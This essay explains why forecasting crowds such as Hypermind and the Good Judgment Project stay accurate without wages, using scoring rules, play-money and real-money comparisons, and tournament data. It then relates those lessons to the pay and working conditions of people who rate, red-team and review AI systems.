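# Why unpaid forecasting crowds stay accurate, and what that means for people who oversee AI

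## Forecasting crowds and AI oversight pools

A forecasting crowd is a large group of people who give probabilities for the same future events, together with a rule that combines their judgements into a single forecast. The events are usually public and have a deadline, such as whether a prime minister will leave office before January or whether two governments will sign a treaty by June. Several well-known crowds work without wages. Members of the forecasting site Metaculus mostly collect points, and traders on the prediction market Manifold bet play money issued by the site. Hypermind, another play-money market, also gives prizes to its best traders. For years, its probabilities have closely matched how often the events happened.

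"Unpaid" is often a loose description of forecasting crowds. The Good Judgment Project was a university team in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project paid forecasters who answered enough questions $150 at the end of the first year and $250 at the end of the second, regardless of accuracy. It rewarded accuracy with a place on a leaderboard, a public ranking by score.

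AI developers depend on crowds too. An oversight pool is the group of people who rate, attack or review an AI system's behaviour for its developer, an evaluator or the public. Whether lessons from the forecasting sites apply to such pools depends on what makes the sites accurate and how similar the two kinds of work are.

### From many judgements to one number

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract trades at 70 units and pays 100 if a treaty goes through, or nothing if it doesn't. A trader who puts the chance at 80% expects the contract to pay 80 units on average, so she buys and pushes the price up, while a trader who puts the chance at 60% sells and pushes it down. The price settles when nobody sees a trade worth making. That price, read as a percentage, is the crowd's forecast, reached without anyone computing an average. Traders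 who are more confident bet more and move the price further, and those who bet well have more to bet with later.

In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly. An algorithm combines them into one estimate, and each person gets an accuracy score once the outcome is known, according to a Scientific American article by researchers who tested the method on large crowds of non-experts. The simplest way to combine the forecasts is to take the plain mean. More elaborate formulas discount old forecasts, give more weight to people with good records, and push the result away from 50%. They push it because each forecaster usually has only part of the evidence and is rightly cautious, which leaves the mean closer to 50% than the pooled evidence warrants. One common formula replaces the mean p with p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which turns 70% into about 84%.

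Whether markets or polls look more accurate can depend on the formula used to combine the poll forecasts. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a study in *Management Science*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls and had them forecast 261 events. Market prices beat the simple mean of the poll forecasts. Team polls beat the market once the researchers applied all three adjustments, and the polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

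Random assignment still leaves different people in each group. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) had the same participants trade on geopolitical events and state their beliefs about them. Combining prices with stated beliefs gave significantly more accurate forecasts than prices alone, so Dana and colleagues concluded that the stated beliefs held information that market prices did not reflect.

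### Calibration, accuracy and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should occur. Accuracy is how close each forecast is to what happened. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be useless. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

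The Brier score measures accuracy as squared error. Mellers and colleagues used the version that adds up the squared error on each possible outcome and runs from 0, the best score, to 2, the worst. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance of happening and a 10% chance of not happening. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62, about eighty times as high. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens. Other researchers count only one of the two terms, which halves every score and gives a scale from 0 to 1, so readers need to know the scale to interpret a Brier score.

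The same paper splits the score into parts: Brier score = calibration − resolution + variability. Calibration is an error term here, and zero is perfect. Resolution is the skill of telling apart the events that will happen from those that will not. Variability depends only on how common the events are, and no forecaster can do anything about it. On the 0 to 1 scale the full expression is

(1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

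where N is the number of forecasts, nₖ the number in group k (all the forecasts that state the same probability fₖ), oₖ the share of events in that group that happened, and o the share of all events that happened.

Suppose that 60 of 200 events happen, and that some forecasters can pick out a group of 50 events of which 45 happen. Of the remaining 150, 15 happen. On the 0 to 2 scale, variability is 0.42 for every forecaster. The other values are as follows.

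| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 30% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Says 90% on the 50 events, 10% on the 150 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Says 100% on the 50 events, 0% on the 150 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The overconfident forecaster in the bottom row is worse calibrated than the one who repeats the base rate, but far more accurate. A site that advertises only its calibration therefore leaves out its accuracy, which is more useful to know.

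The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected score on the 0 to 2 scale is 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.42 by reporting 70%, 0.50 by reporting 90%, and 0.60 by reporting 100%. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 by reporting 70% but only 0.30 by reporting 100%, and so would do best by claiming certainty.

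### What could make a crowd accurate without money at stake

Five explanations come up across the cases: selection, intrinsic motivation, feedback, leaderboards and aggregation. Their effects are hard to separate because most sites combine all five.

Selection covers who joins, who leaves and whose judgement gets more weight. The Good Judgment Project admitted only people with a bachelor's degree who had taken about two hours of psychological and political tests, and 64% of those it admitted had some postgraduate training. Random assignment within such a group can show that one way of working beats another, but not how well people who never wanted to forecast would do. To learn that, an organiser would have to require some of them to take part, or at least follow the forecasters who quit.

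Intrinsic motivation means doing a task for its interest, its purpose or the wish to learn. Effort beyond what the pay requires is suggestive evidence of it. Mellers and colleagues required 25 questions a year, and their forecasters averaged 48 in the first year and 65 in the second. But the forecasters could also see a leaderboard, so they may have answered extra questions out of interest in the subject or a desire to rank highly. An experiment would have to vary pay at random while showing everyone the same scores, then measure both how much people did and how well. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022), a blog post on Manifold and Metaculus, raised the speculative but reasonable possibility that Manifold held together only because its users were having fun and did not care about the incentives.

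The case for feedback rests partly on older research, which found that weather forecasters predicting rain, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors were all well calibrated. All three groups learn promptly and unambiguously how they did. But this is a correlation across occupations, and these people also chose the work and kept at it, which might explain their calibration too. Hiding scores from a random half of a crowd would be a better test of whether feedback helps.

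Leaderboards also give feedback, since a ranking tells people how they are doing. To separate the effect of ranking from that of feedback, an organiser could show everyone their own score privately and show the ranking only to some. Ranking may not improve forecasts. Under a proper scoring rule, people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but someone who cares only about finishing first among hundreds may do better by exaggerating and hoping for luck. Points can also reward volume. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of one forecaster who spends an hour on a single question and another who spends ten seconds on each of 360 questions. If every forecast earns a few points on average, the second may well rank higher.

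Aggregation is the easiest to test, because an analyst can keep the same forecasts and change only the formula. It partly overlaps with selection, though, because the formula can favour skilled forecasters after everyone has joined. Pavel Atanasov, one of the researchers on the market and poll experiment, explains in Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets* that the team used people's track records and behaviour to give more weight to the more skilled forecasters and less to the rest.

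None of these tests shows whether money would have added anything. For that, the same questions need forecasts under both real and play stakes.

### Who checks AI systems, and for how much

Oversight work consists mainly of rating answers, red-teaming, and reviewing flagged or high-stakes output. The people who do it range from well-paid specialists to part-time interns.

Raters compare or grade a model's answers, and developers use these ratings to train and evaluate the model. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Intermediaries supply much of this labour. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the research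 organisation SOMO, Silva counted at least 30 firms that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and warned that the count was probably incomplete.

Figures for raters' pay differ by a factor of more than five. Mercor, a San Francisco company, hires professionals to grade AI work such as financial memos and legal briefs against detailed rubrics. According to Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*, Mercor claimed an average rate of $86 an hour, with listings from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and said it had hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them based in the United States. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Some of those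 workers did rating or red-teaming.

Neither number describes the whole workforce. Mercor's is a company's own figure for specialists, while the union found its respondents through social media and worker networks, which may reach dissatisfied workers more easily. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a job board's listings page, showed a median between the two in early December 2026, at $50 across 3,262 advertised rates. Advertised rates can overstate earnings because many workers aren't paid while they wait for tasks. In the union's survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone on the survey's median wage and hours who waits eight unpaid hours a week makes about $11.76 for each hour at the computer.

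Working conditions can also affect the quality of the judgements. More than half of the workers whose tasks came with a time estimate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the estimate was often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

A red-teamer tries to make an AI system fail so that its developer can fix the failure. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) defines the practice as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation. It also notes that most in-house red-teamers know little about language, culture, history, law or ethics. Advertised pay is high. On 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for red-teaming and AI safety roles open to US residents was $90 an hour, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, with platform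 medians from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery.

Inside organisations, red-teaming can have much lower standing. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), one participant described a government project in which six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side, and another described a red team of four part-time interns. Two anecdotes do not establish a norm, but they contrast sharply with the rate of $150 an hour. The work also puts a strain on people that forecasting does not, because they have to simulate harmful content as well as read it. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that little research exists on how this affects their mental health.

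Reviewers decide what to do about particular cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They then dismiss it, escalate it or find a violation, for which the company can ban the user. If the danger to others looks imminent and credible, the company notifies the police. OpenAI gave no headcount or pay for these reviewers, but its *Helping people when they need it most* says a small team handles threats to others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

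### What settles a judgement

Forecasts can be scored against events, but oversight judgements often can't. If people forecast whether two governments will sign a treaty by the end of June, everyone who gave a probability can be scored once the month is over. When a rater prefers one answer to another, no later event shows whether the rater was right. Red-teaming comes closest to forecasting, because a model that prints the forbidden instructions has plainly failed. Even so, people can still disagree about whether a borderline output counts, and a hundred failed attacks do not prove that the system is safe. A reviewer who dismisses a real threat may learn of the mistake when someone is harmed, but one who bans a harmless user will seldom learn what that user would have done.

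The lack of an outcome affects some of the five explanations more than others. Feedback, leaderboards and giving more weight to people with good records all require a score. Interest in the work does not, and neither does averaging independent opinions, though without an outcome nobody can check how much the averaging helped. In place of an outcome, organisers can use known-answer items (tasks whose right answer they already have), agreement among judges, or the client's approval. The fact-checking system Community Notes and scientific journals both look at agreement, in different ways. The crowdwork platforms that Silva describes already use approval, paying a worker for a task only if the client accepts the result, so the safest answer for a rater on those terms is the one the client expects.

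## Play money against real money

In 2003, Emile Servan-Schreiber, a cognitive scientist who ran the play-money site NewsFutures, bet the economist Justin Wolfers that a play-money prediction market would forecast about as well as a real-money one. The experiment ended in a draw, so Servan-Schreiber won the bet, as he recalls in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026). Many economists believe that prediction markets work because traders risk their own money, but if that were right, the play-money market should have forecast the same events noticeably worse.

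### One football season, two sites

Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared NewsFutures with TradeSports, a real-money exchange in Ireland, on 208 professional American football games between September and December 2003. A program recorded the last price of each team's contract on each site before noon on game day. The traders did not know that anyone was sampling their prices.

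NewsFutures was free to join and gave each new trader a small amount of play money, with more for anyone whose balance fell too low. Every month the richest traders could bid their play money for a few prizes worth a few hundred dollars. Some of them had built up 20,000 times the starting allowance, so a newcomer had little hope of outbidding them.

The researchers also entered both sets of prices in ProbabilityFootball, an online contest in which 1,947 people gave probabilities for the same games. The contest used a proper scoring rule that awarded 100 − 400q² points for each game, where q is the probability given to the team that lost. A contestant who gave a team a 90% chance gained 96 points if that team won and lost 224 if it didn't.

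| | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) | Mean of the contestants' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.443 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.468 | 0.467 | 0.476 |
| Mean logarithmic score (closer to 0 is better) | −0.631 | −0.631 | −0.649 |
| Contest points per game | 12.410 | 12.427 | 9.323 |
| Rank after 14 weeks | 12th | 11th | 39th |
| Rank after 21 weeks | 8th | 6th | – |

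No difference between the two markets came close to statistical significance. Servan-Schreiber and Wolfers's team randomly swapped the two sites' predictions 10,000 times to see how often chance alone produced a gap as large as the real one. The same test detected NewsFutures' small lead over the contestants' average, so it would probably have detected a gap of that size between the markets too. Both sites were also well calibrated. TradeSports' prices implied that its favourites would win about 135 games, and they won 135. NewsFutures' prices implied about 136 wins, and its favourites won 139.

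Football games were hard for anyone to predict well, though. Squaring the second row of the table gives Brier scores of about 0.22 for both markets on the scale from 0 to 1, where someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The two markets' prices differed by 3.4 points on average, and a trader who used either site's prices to pick bets on the other would, on paper, have made a profit of 4.8% in one direction and 8.0% in the other. Each site's prices evidently held some information that the other's lacked.

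Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggested that two opposing effects might explain why play money and real money tied. Real money gives people a stronger incentive to look for information and to bet more when they are more confident. But it also gives more influence to people who are rich for reasons unrelated to forecasting, such as an inheritance. On a play-money site, people can only get rich by forecasting well, so influence should follow skill more closely. They offered this as speculation, and their experiment could not measure either effect separately. They also pointed out that newspapers and television already scrutinise football teams every day, which leaves traders with less to find out themselves. If real money helps mainly by motivating people to look for information, it should matter more for events with less coverage.

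### Events beyond football

Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) compared the same two sites, adding other sports, politics and the direction of financial markets. According to Luckner's doctoral thesis, *Predictive Power of Markets* (2008), they again found no significant difference for team sports. For everything else, TradeSports was slightly but significantly more accurate, even though it averaged only 201 contracts traded per event, compared with 7,600 on NewsFutures.

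Rosenbloom and Notz had two explanations. Traders on either site can look up bookmakers' odds for a basketball game, but people who know something valuable about other events may prefer to use it where they can earn money. They also suspected that play-money sites keep bad traders who would eventually run out of cash in a real-money market. This fits NewsFutures, which gave its poorest traders more play money, so the result may reflect that site's rules more than play money in general.

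Gruca, Berg and Cipriano (2008) got a different result in *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*, which compared box-office forecasts for 19 films released between 1998 and 2007. The play-money forecasts came from the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a web game, and the real-money ones from the Iowa Electronic Market, which the University of Iowa runs for research. The mean error, as a share of the average of forecast and outcome, was 31% for play money and 41% for real money. With so few films, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). However, the real-money market picked the correct range of takings for ten films, and the play-money market for nine.

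The Iowa markets were a weak test of real money. They admitted only people with an academic affiliation and capped each account at $500. In nine of them, every trader was a business student who had received $5 or $10 to trade with and had to make at least two trades for a course. Gruca and colleagues acknowledge that people who gamble with someone else's money may take more risks than they would with their own. So the film study shows that small real stakes brought no visible benefit among students who were required to trade, which is a narrower finding than the headline comparison suggests.

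These studies all compare two sites with different software, members and rules. The New Zealand site iPredict avoided part of that problem by running real-money and play-money contracts side by side. *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets* (Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy, 2010) analysed 44,169 trading observations from iPredict. Across all trading, play money was more accurate, but not significantly so. When the paper compared contracts on the same events, real money was significantly more accurate. The matched comparison deserves more trust, because the reversal shows how much the choice of questions can distort an overall average.

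It is the best evidence here that real money helps, though the amounts were tiny. The New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, recalls in *Kalshi's billion-dollar rise shows what iPredict couldn't achieve in NZ* that accounts holding five or ten dollars were common. It is hard to believe anyone did hours of research to protect five dollars. Perhaps even a small deposit keeps out people who would trade carelessly, in which case the money helped more by selecting traders than by motivating them. Matching the events does not settle this, because the traders of the two kinds of contract may still have differed.

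Some uses of a prediction market depend more on how prices react to news than on the final probability. *Event Studies in Real- and Play-Money Prediction Markets*, by Slamka, Soukhoroukova and Spann, tests whether those reactions can measure an event's impact, and reports valid results with both play money and real money.

### Three ways to pay sixty students

How a site distributes rewards may matter as much as whether traders stake their own money. Luckner compared three ways of paying traders, using 60 students at the University of Karlsruhe during the 2006 football World Cup. He randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, and each group traded play money in its own set of markets on the last 20 matches. Every group had the same reward budget, an average of €50 per student. In one group, each student received a flat €50, much as the Good Judgment Project paid flat fees. In another, the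 three best traders won €500, €300 and €200, and the rest got nothing. In the third, each student's payment rose and fell with the value of their account.

Each match had three contracts, one for a win by each team and one for a draw at the end of normal time. Luckner expected that payment in proportion to results would work best and the flat fee worst.

| | Flat fee | Prizes for the top three | Payment in proportion to results |
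|---|---|---|---|
| Trades | 1,520 | 962 | 1,319 |
| Matches with no trading at all | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Matches where the highest-priced outcome occurred | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Average sum of the three prices (should be 100) | 97.72 | 102.83 | 53.30 |

The market's favourite came in least often under proportional payment, less often than a random pick among the three outcomes would have. Prices under that scheme also added up to only about half of what they should have. Luckner attributes this to fear of loss. These students had €50 in hand and could lose some of it with every trade, so buyers offered little, while a minimum trading requirement pushed sellers to accept low prices. In a separate test with real cash lotteries, nearly three quarters of the 50 students were risk-averse. The students competing for prizes had nothing to lose and bid more freely. Their prices also tracked the frequency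 of outcomes best, with a correlation of 0.85, against 0.51 under proportional payment and no significant correlation under the flat fee.

These results are uncertain because there were only twenty matches per group, and many markets were so thin that traders could not profit from obvious mispricing. Luckner reports a significant difference between the success rates of 45% and 20% (p = 0.024), but an ordinary chi-square test on nine correct matches against four gives about 0.09. The trial also had no unpaid group. However, it used random assignment, unlike the comparisons between sites, and it gives a plausible reason to worry that tying pay closely to results can make cautious people trade badly. Luckner doubted that the result would apply to public real-money sites, whose members have chosen to gamble and may enjoy risk.

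### How a fixed budget selects

An example with two traders illustrates the claim that play money gives influence to skilled forecasters. Each starts with 100 units of play money. One thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other thinks 50%. Both use Kelly betting, which makes wealth grow fastest in the long run if the bettor's beliefs are right. Here that means dividing all their money between "yes" and "no" contracts in proportion to their beliefs. The first trader spends 80 on yes and 20 on no, and the second spends 50 on each.

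The two traders bet 130 of the market's 200 units on yes, so the price of a yes contract that pays 1 settles at 130/200 = 0.65. This is also the average of their beliefs, weighted by money. If the event happens, the confident trader has 80/0.65 = 123 winning contracts and the other has 50/0.65 = 77. If neither changes their mind before a similar event, the price for that event will be (123 × 0.8 + 77 × 0.5)/200 = 0.68. The crowd's forecast will have moved towards the belief of the trader who did better.

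One event is weak evidence of who forecasts better, and its outcome can leave the worse forecaster with the larger budget. Had the event not happened, the confident trader would have held 57 and the other 143, and the next price would have been 0.59. Luck matters less over many events. The table follows the same two traders through ten events, eight of which happen, as the confident trader expects.

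| | Money of the trader who says 0.8 | Money of the trader who says 0.5 | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 0.65 |
| After one event that happens | 123 | 77 | 0.68 |
| After ten events, eight of which happen | 175 | 25 | 0.76 |
| The same, if the site then tops up the poorer trader to 100 | 175 | 100 | 0.69 |

A refill undoes much of the selection, and outside wealth can too. If the trader who says 50% had arrived with 1,000 units, the opening price would have been 0.53, and after the same ten events it would have reached only 0.62. People can bring such sums into a real-money market whenever they like, but a play-money site can forbid it, as long as it also stops people from opening extra accounts.

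The example assumes that traders bet by formula and never change their views, and there is little evidence that actual crowds improve this way. Gruca and colleagues looked for such improvement in the Hollywood Stock Exchange's forecasts of opening weekends for 568 films. The mean error was 37% in 1999, 30% in 2000, 33% in 2001 and 36% in 2002, with no significant change over the period. But the game grew from 350,000 players in 1999 to more than a million by May 2003, and every newcomer received two million play dollars. The money given to these inexperienced players may have offset any accuracy gained from veterans having more to bet.

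Like any weighting by track record, selection by budget needs outcomes, so among AI raters it could work only on known-answer items.

### Hypermind's twelve years

When Servan-Schreiber launched Hypermind in 2014, he gave everyone the same amount of play money and didn't allow refills, so traders who lose their play money also lose their influence. The best traders split yearly cash prizes in proportion to their play-money profits.

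*Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) analyses the site's whole history to July 2026, covering 1,141 markets with a clear winner and 981,180 trades. About 70% of the markets were about elections and geopolitics, and 21% were about economics. Hypermind paid out €72,000 in prizes for them over the 12 years, or about €63 per market and seven cents per trade. That is very little money, though the yearly prize may have been worth some effort to a trader near the top of the ranking.

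Prices were very well calibrated. When they were sorted into bands five percentage points wide, the average gap between the price and how often the events happened was just under one point. Prices were also accurate. On the Brier scale from 0 to 2, markets with two outcomes averaged 0.249 over their lifetimes, against 0.5 for someone who always says 50%. On its yes/no questions, Hypermind scored 0.222, while a forecaster who always said "no" would have scored 0.767, so Hypermind did not just look skilful because it asked about many unlikely events.

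Servan-Schreiber chose Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest real-money prediction markets, for comparison. The sites have listed very few identical questions, so he used Brier.fyi, an independent project that had identified 259 Polymarket markets and 183 Kalshi markets with close counterparts on other platforms. He scored each site's price halfway through a market's life, this time on the 0-to-1 scale.

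| | Hypermind | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint Brier score, each site's own mix of topics | 0.119 | 0.165 | 0.199 |
| Midpoint Brier score, adjusted to Hypermind's mix | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.151 |

The adjustment matters because both real-money sites did worst on sport, which Hypermind hardly covers. But it is rough. Economics makes up 21% of Hypermind's mix but only 7% of the Kalshi sample, so about 13 Kalshi markets account for a fifth of Kalshi's adjusted score. Adjusting for topic also does not make the questions equally hard, since a close election and one with an obvious winner both count as politics.

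Hypermind's score may also look better than it should because Servan-Schreiber scored each answer to a question with several possible answers separately, as if it were its own yes/no question. Someone who knows nothing about a five-way race and gives each candidate 20% then scores 0.16, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% on a two-way question. This probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because Hypermind's two-outcome markets alone averaged 0.249 on the longer scale, or about 0.125 on this one. But that figure covers the whole time the markets were open, so it isn't a midpoint score either.

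The three sites were almost equally well calibrated, with average errors of 1.8 percentage points for Hypermind, 2.0 for Polymarket and 1.6 for Kalshi. Servan-Schreiber adds that Hypermind's error, unlike the other two, is statistically indistinguishable from perfect calibration. This is weaker evidence for Hypermind than it seems, because he had only 3,371 Hypermind outcomes, against 347,373 for Kalshi, and a small error is harder to detect in a small sample.

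Servan-Schreiber founded Hypermind and has made his living from such markets for 25 years, so he has an interest in the result. But he concludes only that the sites are very likely in the same range, and he says that a conclusive test would need prices taken at the same moment on identically worded questions. He has also published the trades and outcomes, so others can check the scores. The trade file gives the time, market, outcome, price and quantity of each trade but not who made it, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether money flowed to the better forecasters. There is also no version of Hypermind with refills to compare it with. The record shows that a play-money market with small prizes can forecast politics well for years, but not that the ban on refills is the reason.

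He has weaker evidence for his claim in the Bloomberg opinion piece that Hypermind beat two real-money markets on the political shocks of 2016 and 2017. The claim rests on four events: the Brexit vote, Donald Trump's nomination, his election, and Emmanuel Macron's victory in France. On average, Hypermind was 16% more accurate than PredictIt, an American market, and 17% more accurate than Betfair, a British exchange. But picking events because they surprised people favours whichever market was least sure of the expected result.

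### The case for real stakes

Crane and Strumpf (2026) present a recent, well-documented version of the statisticians' and economists' case for money in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. They obtained anonymised trades from Kalshi's markets on the 2024 US elections and asked how a crowd that was 86% male and half under 30 could produce accurate prices. They concluded that most users had little influence. The 0.2% of users with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 78.7% of the volume, while the 13% who traded only once accounted for 0.1%.

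People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, who lost. They bought at prices that implied a 44% chance of winning but won only 28% of the time. The heaviest traders paid prices that implied 52% and won 51% of the time. Among all users with more than 100 trades, the politics of a trader's neighbourhood did not predict which side they bet on. This supports the marginal-trader hypothesis, an older idea that a few active, unbiased traders set the price while everyone else makes the usual mistakes. Crane and Strumpf argue that the prospect of profit leads such traders to bet on what they expect rather than what they want.

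Everyone in the Kalshi data traded real money, so the data cannot show what the same people would have done without it. A small active group can also dominate a play-money market, even though its members have no chance to multiply their own savings. Luckner studied trading during the 2006 World Cup on STOCCER, a public play-money exchange that was about as accurate as professional bookmakers. On average, only 7.6% of a contract's active traders offered to buy and to sell at least 50 shares of it within an hour, but they accounted for 85% of the trading volume. They also finished with about a third more play money than the rest.

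Crane and Strumpf offer more direct evidence about incentives. PredictIt limits each trader to $850 per contract. Its mean Brier score over the last 30 days of the 2024 presidential race was 0.219 on a 0-to-1 scale. The four market-based forecasts without such a cap scored between 0.166 for Polymarket and 0.185 for Kalshi. Forecasting models built on opinion polls did worse than all five, at 0.241 to 0.252. Crane and Strumpf think the cap stops profit-seeking traders from holding enough of the market to set the price.

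Thirty daily scores for one race all depend on a single outcome. PredictIt gave Trump an average of 53% and the uncapped markets gave him 57% to 60%. Because he won, the markets that had put him higher scored better. If he had lost, a steady 53% would have scored about 0.28 and Polymarket's average of 59.5% about 0.35, so the capped market would have scored better. The gap was smaller in the few other contests that PredictIt listed. It scored 0.193 against Kalshi's 0.182 in two battleground states, and 0.119 against 0.117 in two Senate races. The cap also didn't seem to matter in Servan-Schreiber's four events from 2016 and 2017, where capped PredictIt and uncapped Betfair were about equally accurate.

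Even a large and repeated gap would be weak evidence about play money, because a cap changes two things at once. It reduces what a trader can gain from being right, and it stops a good record from turning into influence. The two traders in the earlier example hold 175 and 25 after their ten events. If a new rule limits each trader to 25 per market, their beliefs count equally again and the price drops from 0.76 back to 0.65, even though the skilled trader still has real money at stake.

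Hypermind's traders, by contrast, risk none of their own money, but those who forecast well can bet more and more. A poor score for PredictIt therefore fits both the theory that money motivates traders and the theory that markets work by giving more weight to people who have been right. Crane and Strumpf themselves explain the cap's effect in terms of weight, saying that it keeps the price close to a head count of traders. The film study has the same problem. Iowa's $500 limit held back the real-money side, so the Hollywood Stock Exchange's good results there are weak evidence of how play money would do against an uncapped market.

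## The Good Judgment Project

The organisers of the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned thousands of forecasters to different ways of working. This let them learn more about the effects of those ways of working than they could from comparing two websites, which cannot separate the effect of a site's rules from the effect of the people it attracts.

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA paid five university teams to forecast the same world events. The agency chose the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that IARPA wanted hard questions and avoided events that looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Every day, each team submitted probabilities built from its own crowd's forecasts. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, an overview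 by members of one of the teams, Good Judgment, mentions over a million forecasts from its "volunteers". After two years Good Judgment was so far ahead that the agency stopped funding the other four teams.

### Recruits, fees and rankings

The team found its forecasters through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Their average age was 36, and 83% were men. The degree requirement and two hours of tests probably put off people with only a passing interest, and those who stayed were unusually able. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports on 743 people who forecast in both of the first two years. On a three-item test of whether people can resist a tempting wrong answer, they averaged 2.10, close to the 2.18 averaged by MIT students.

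Year 1 began with 2,246 people, of whom 1,593 stated probabilities and 653 traded in a prediction market. Mellers and colleagues put attrition at 7% in the first year and 3% in the second, but these rates seem to leave out people who finished one season and did not come back for the next. Returnees made up 86% of the second year's participants. If that share holds for all 1,648 people who started Year 2, about 1,420 came back, or 63% of the original crowd. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Developing expert political judgment* that the team did not invite back forecasters who had answered too few questions, so the crowd went through another round of selection between seasons.

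Forecasters had to answer at least 25 questions to earn the flat fee of $150 for the first season or $250 for the second. Those who returned for the second season got another $100, so someone who completed both earned $500, paid in gift certificates. In Year 4, forecasters reported spending about four hours a week on forecasting. That is roughly 155 hours over a nine-month season, so a $250 fee works out to about $1.60 an hour, around a tenth of the median wage in the union's survey of US data workers.

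The only reward for accuracy was status. In each experimental condition, a leaderboard showed the Brier scores of the top 10% of forecasters under their chosen user names, and everyone could see their own score. Team members could also see how their team compared with others. The scores changed whenever a question closed. A forecaster who worked alone and skipped a question received the median score of the others in the same condition, so answering made sense only for those who expected to beat that median. This rule removed the reward that some points systems give for answering many questions. It also let people choose the questions they knew most about, which may have raised accuracy in every condition.

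### Training and teamwork

In Year 1, the researchers randomly assigned the 1,593 poll forecasters to nine conditions, which combined three levels of training with three ways of working. Some got no training, some took a 45-minute online module on probability, and others took one on imagining scenarios. The probability module taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Within each group, some worked alone, some worked alone but saw how the crowd's forecasts were distributed, and the rest joined online teams of up to 25, where they exchanged news, reasons and criticism. For Year 2, the researchers kept only the probability module, solitary work and the teams, now limited to 15 members.

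The table gives average Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale for questions that stayed open at least a month. "Trained" forecasters took the probability module.

| | Year 1: first week | Middle two weeks | Last week | Year 2: first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
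| Saw the crowd's forecasts, untrained | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 | – | – | – |
| Saw the crowd's forecasts, trained | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 | – | – | – |
| Team, untrained | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite team | – | – | – | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

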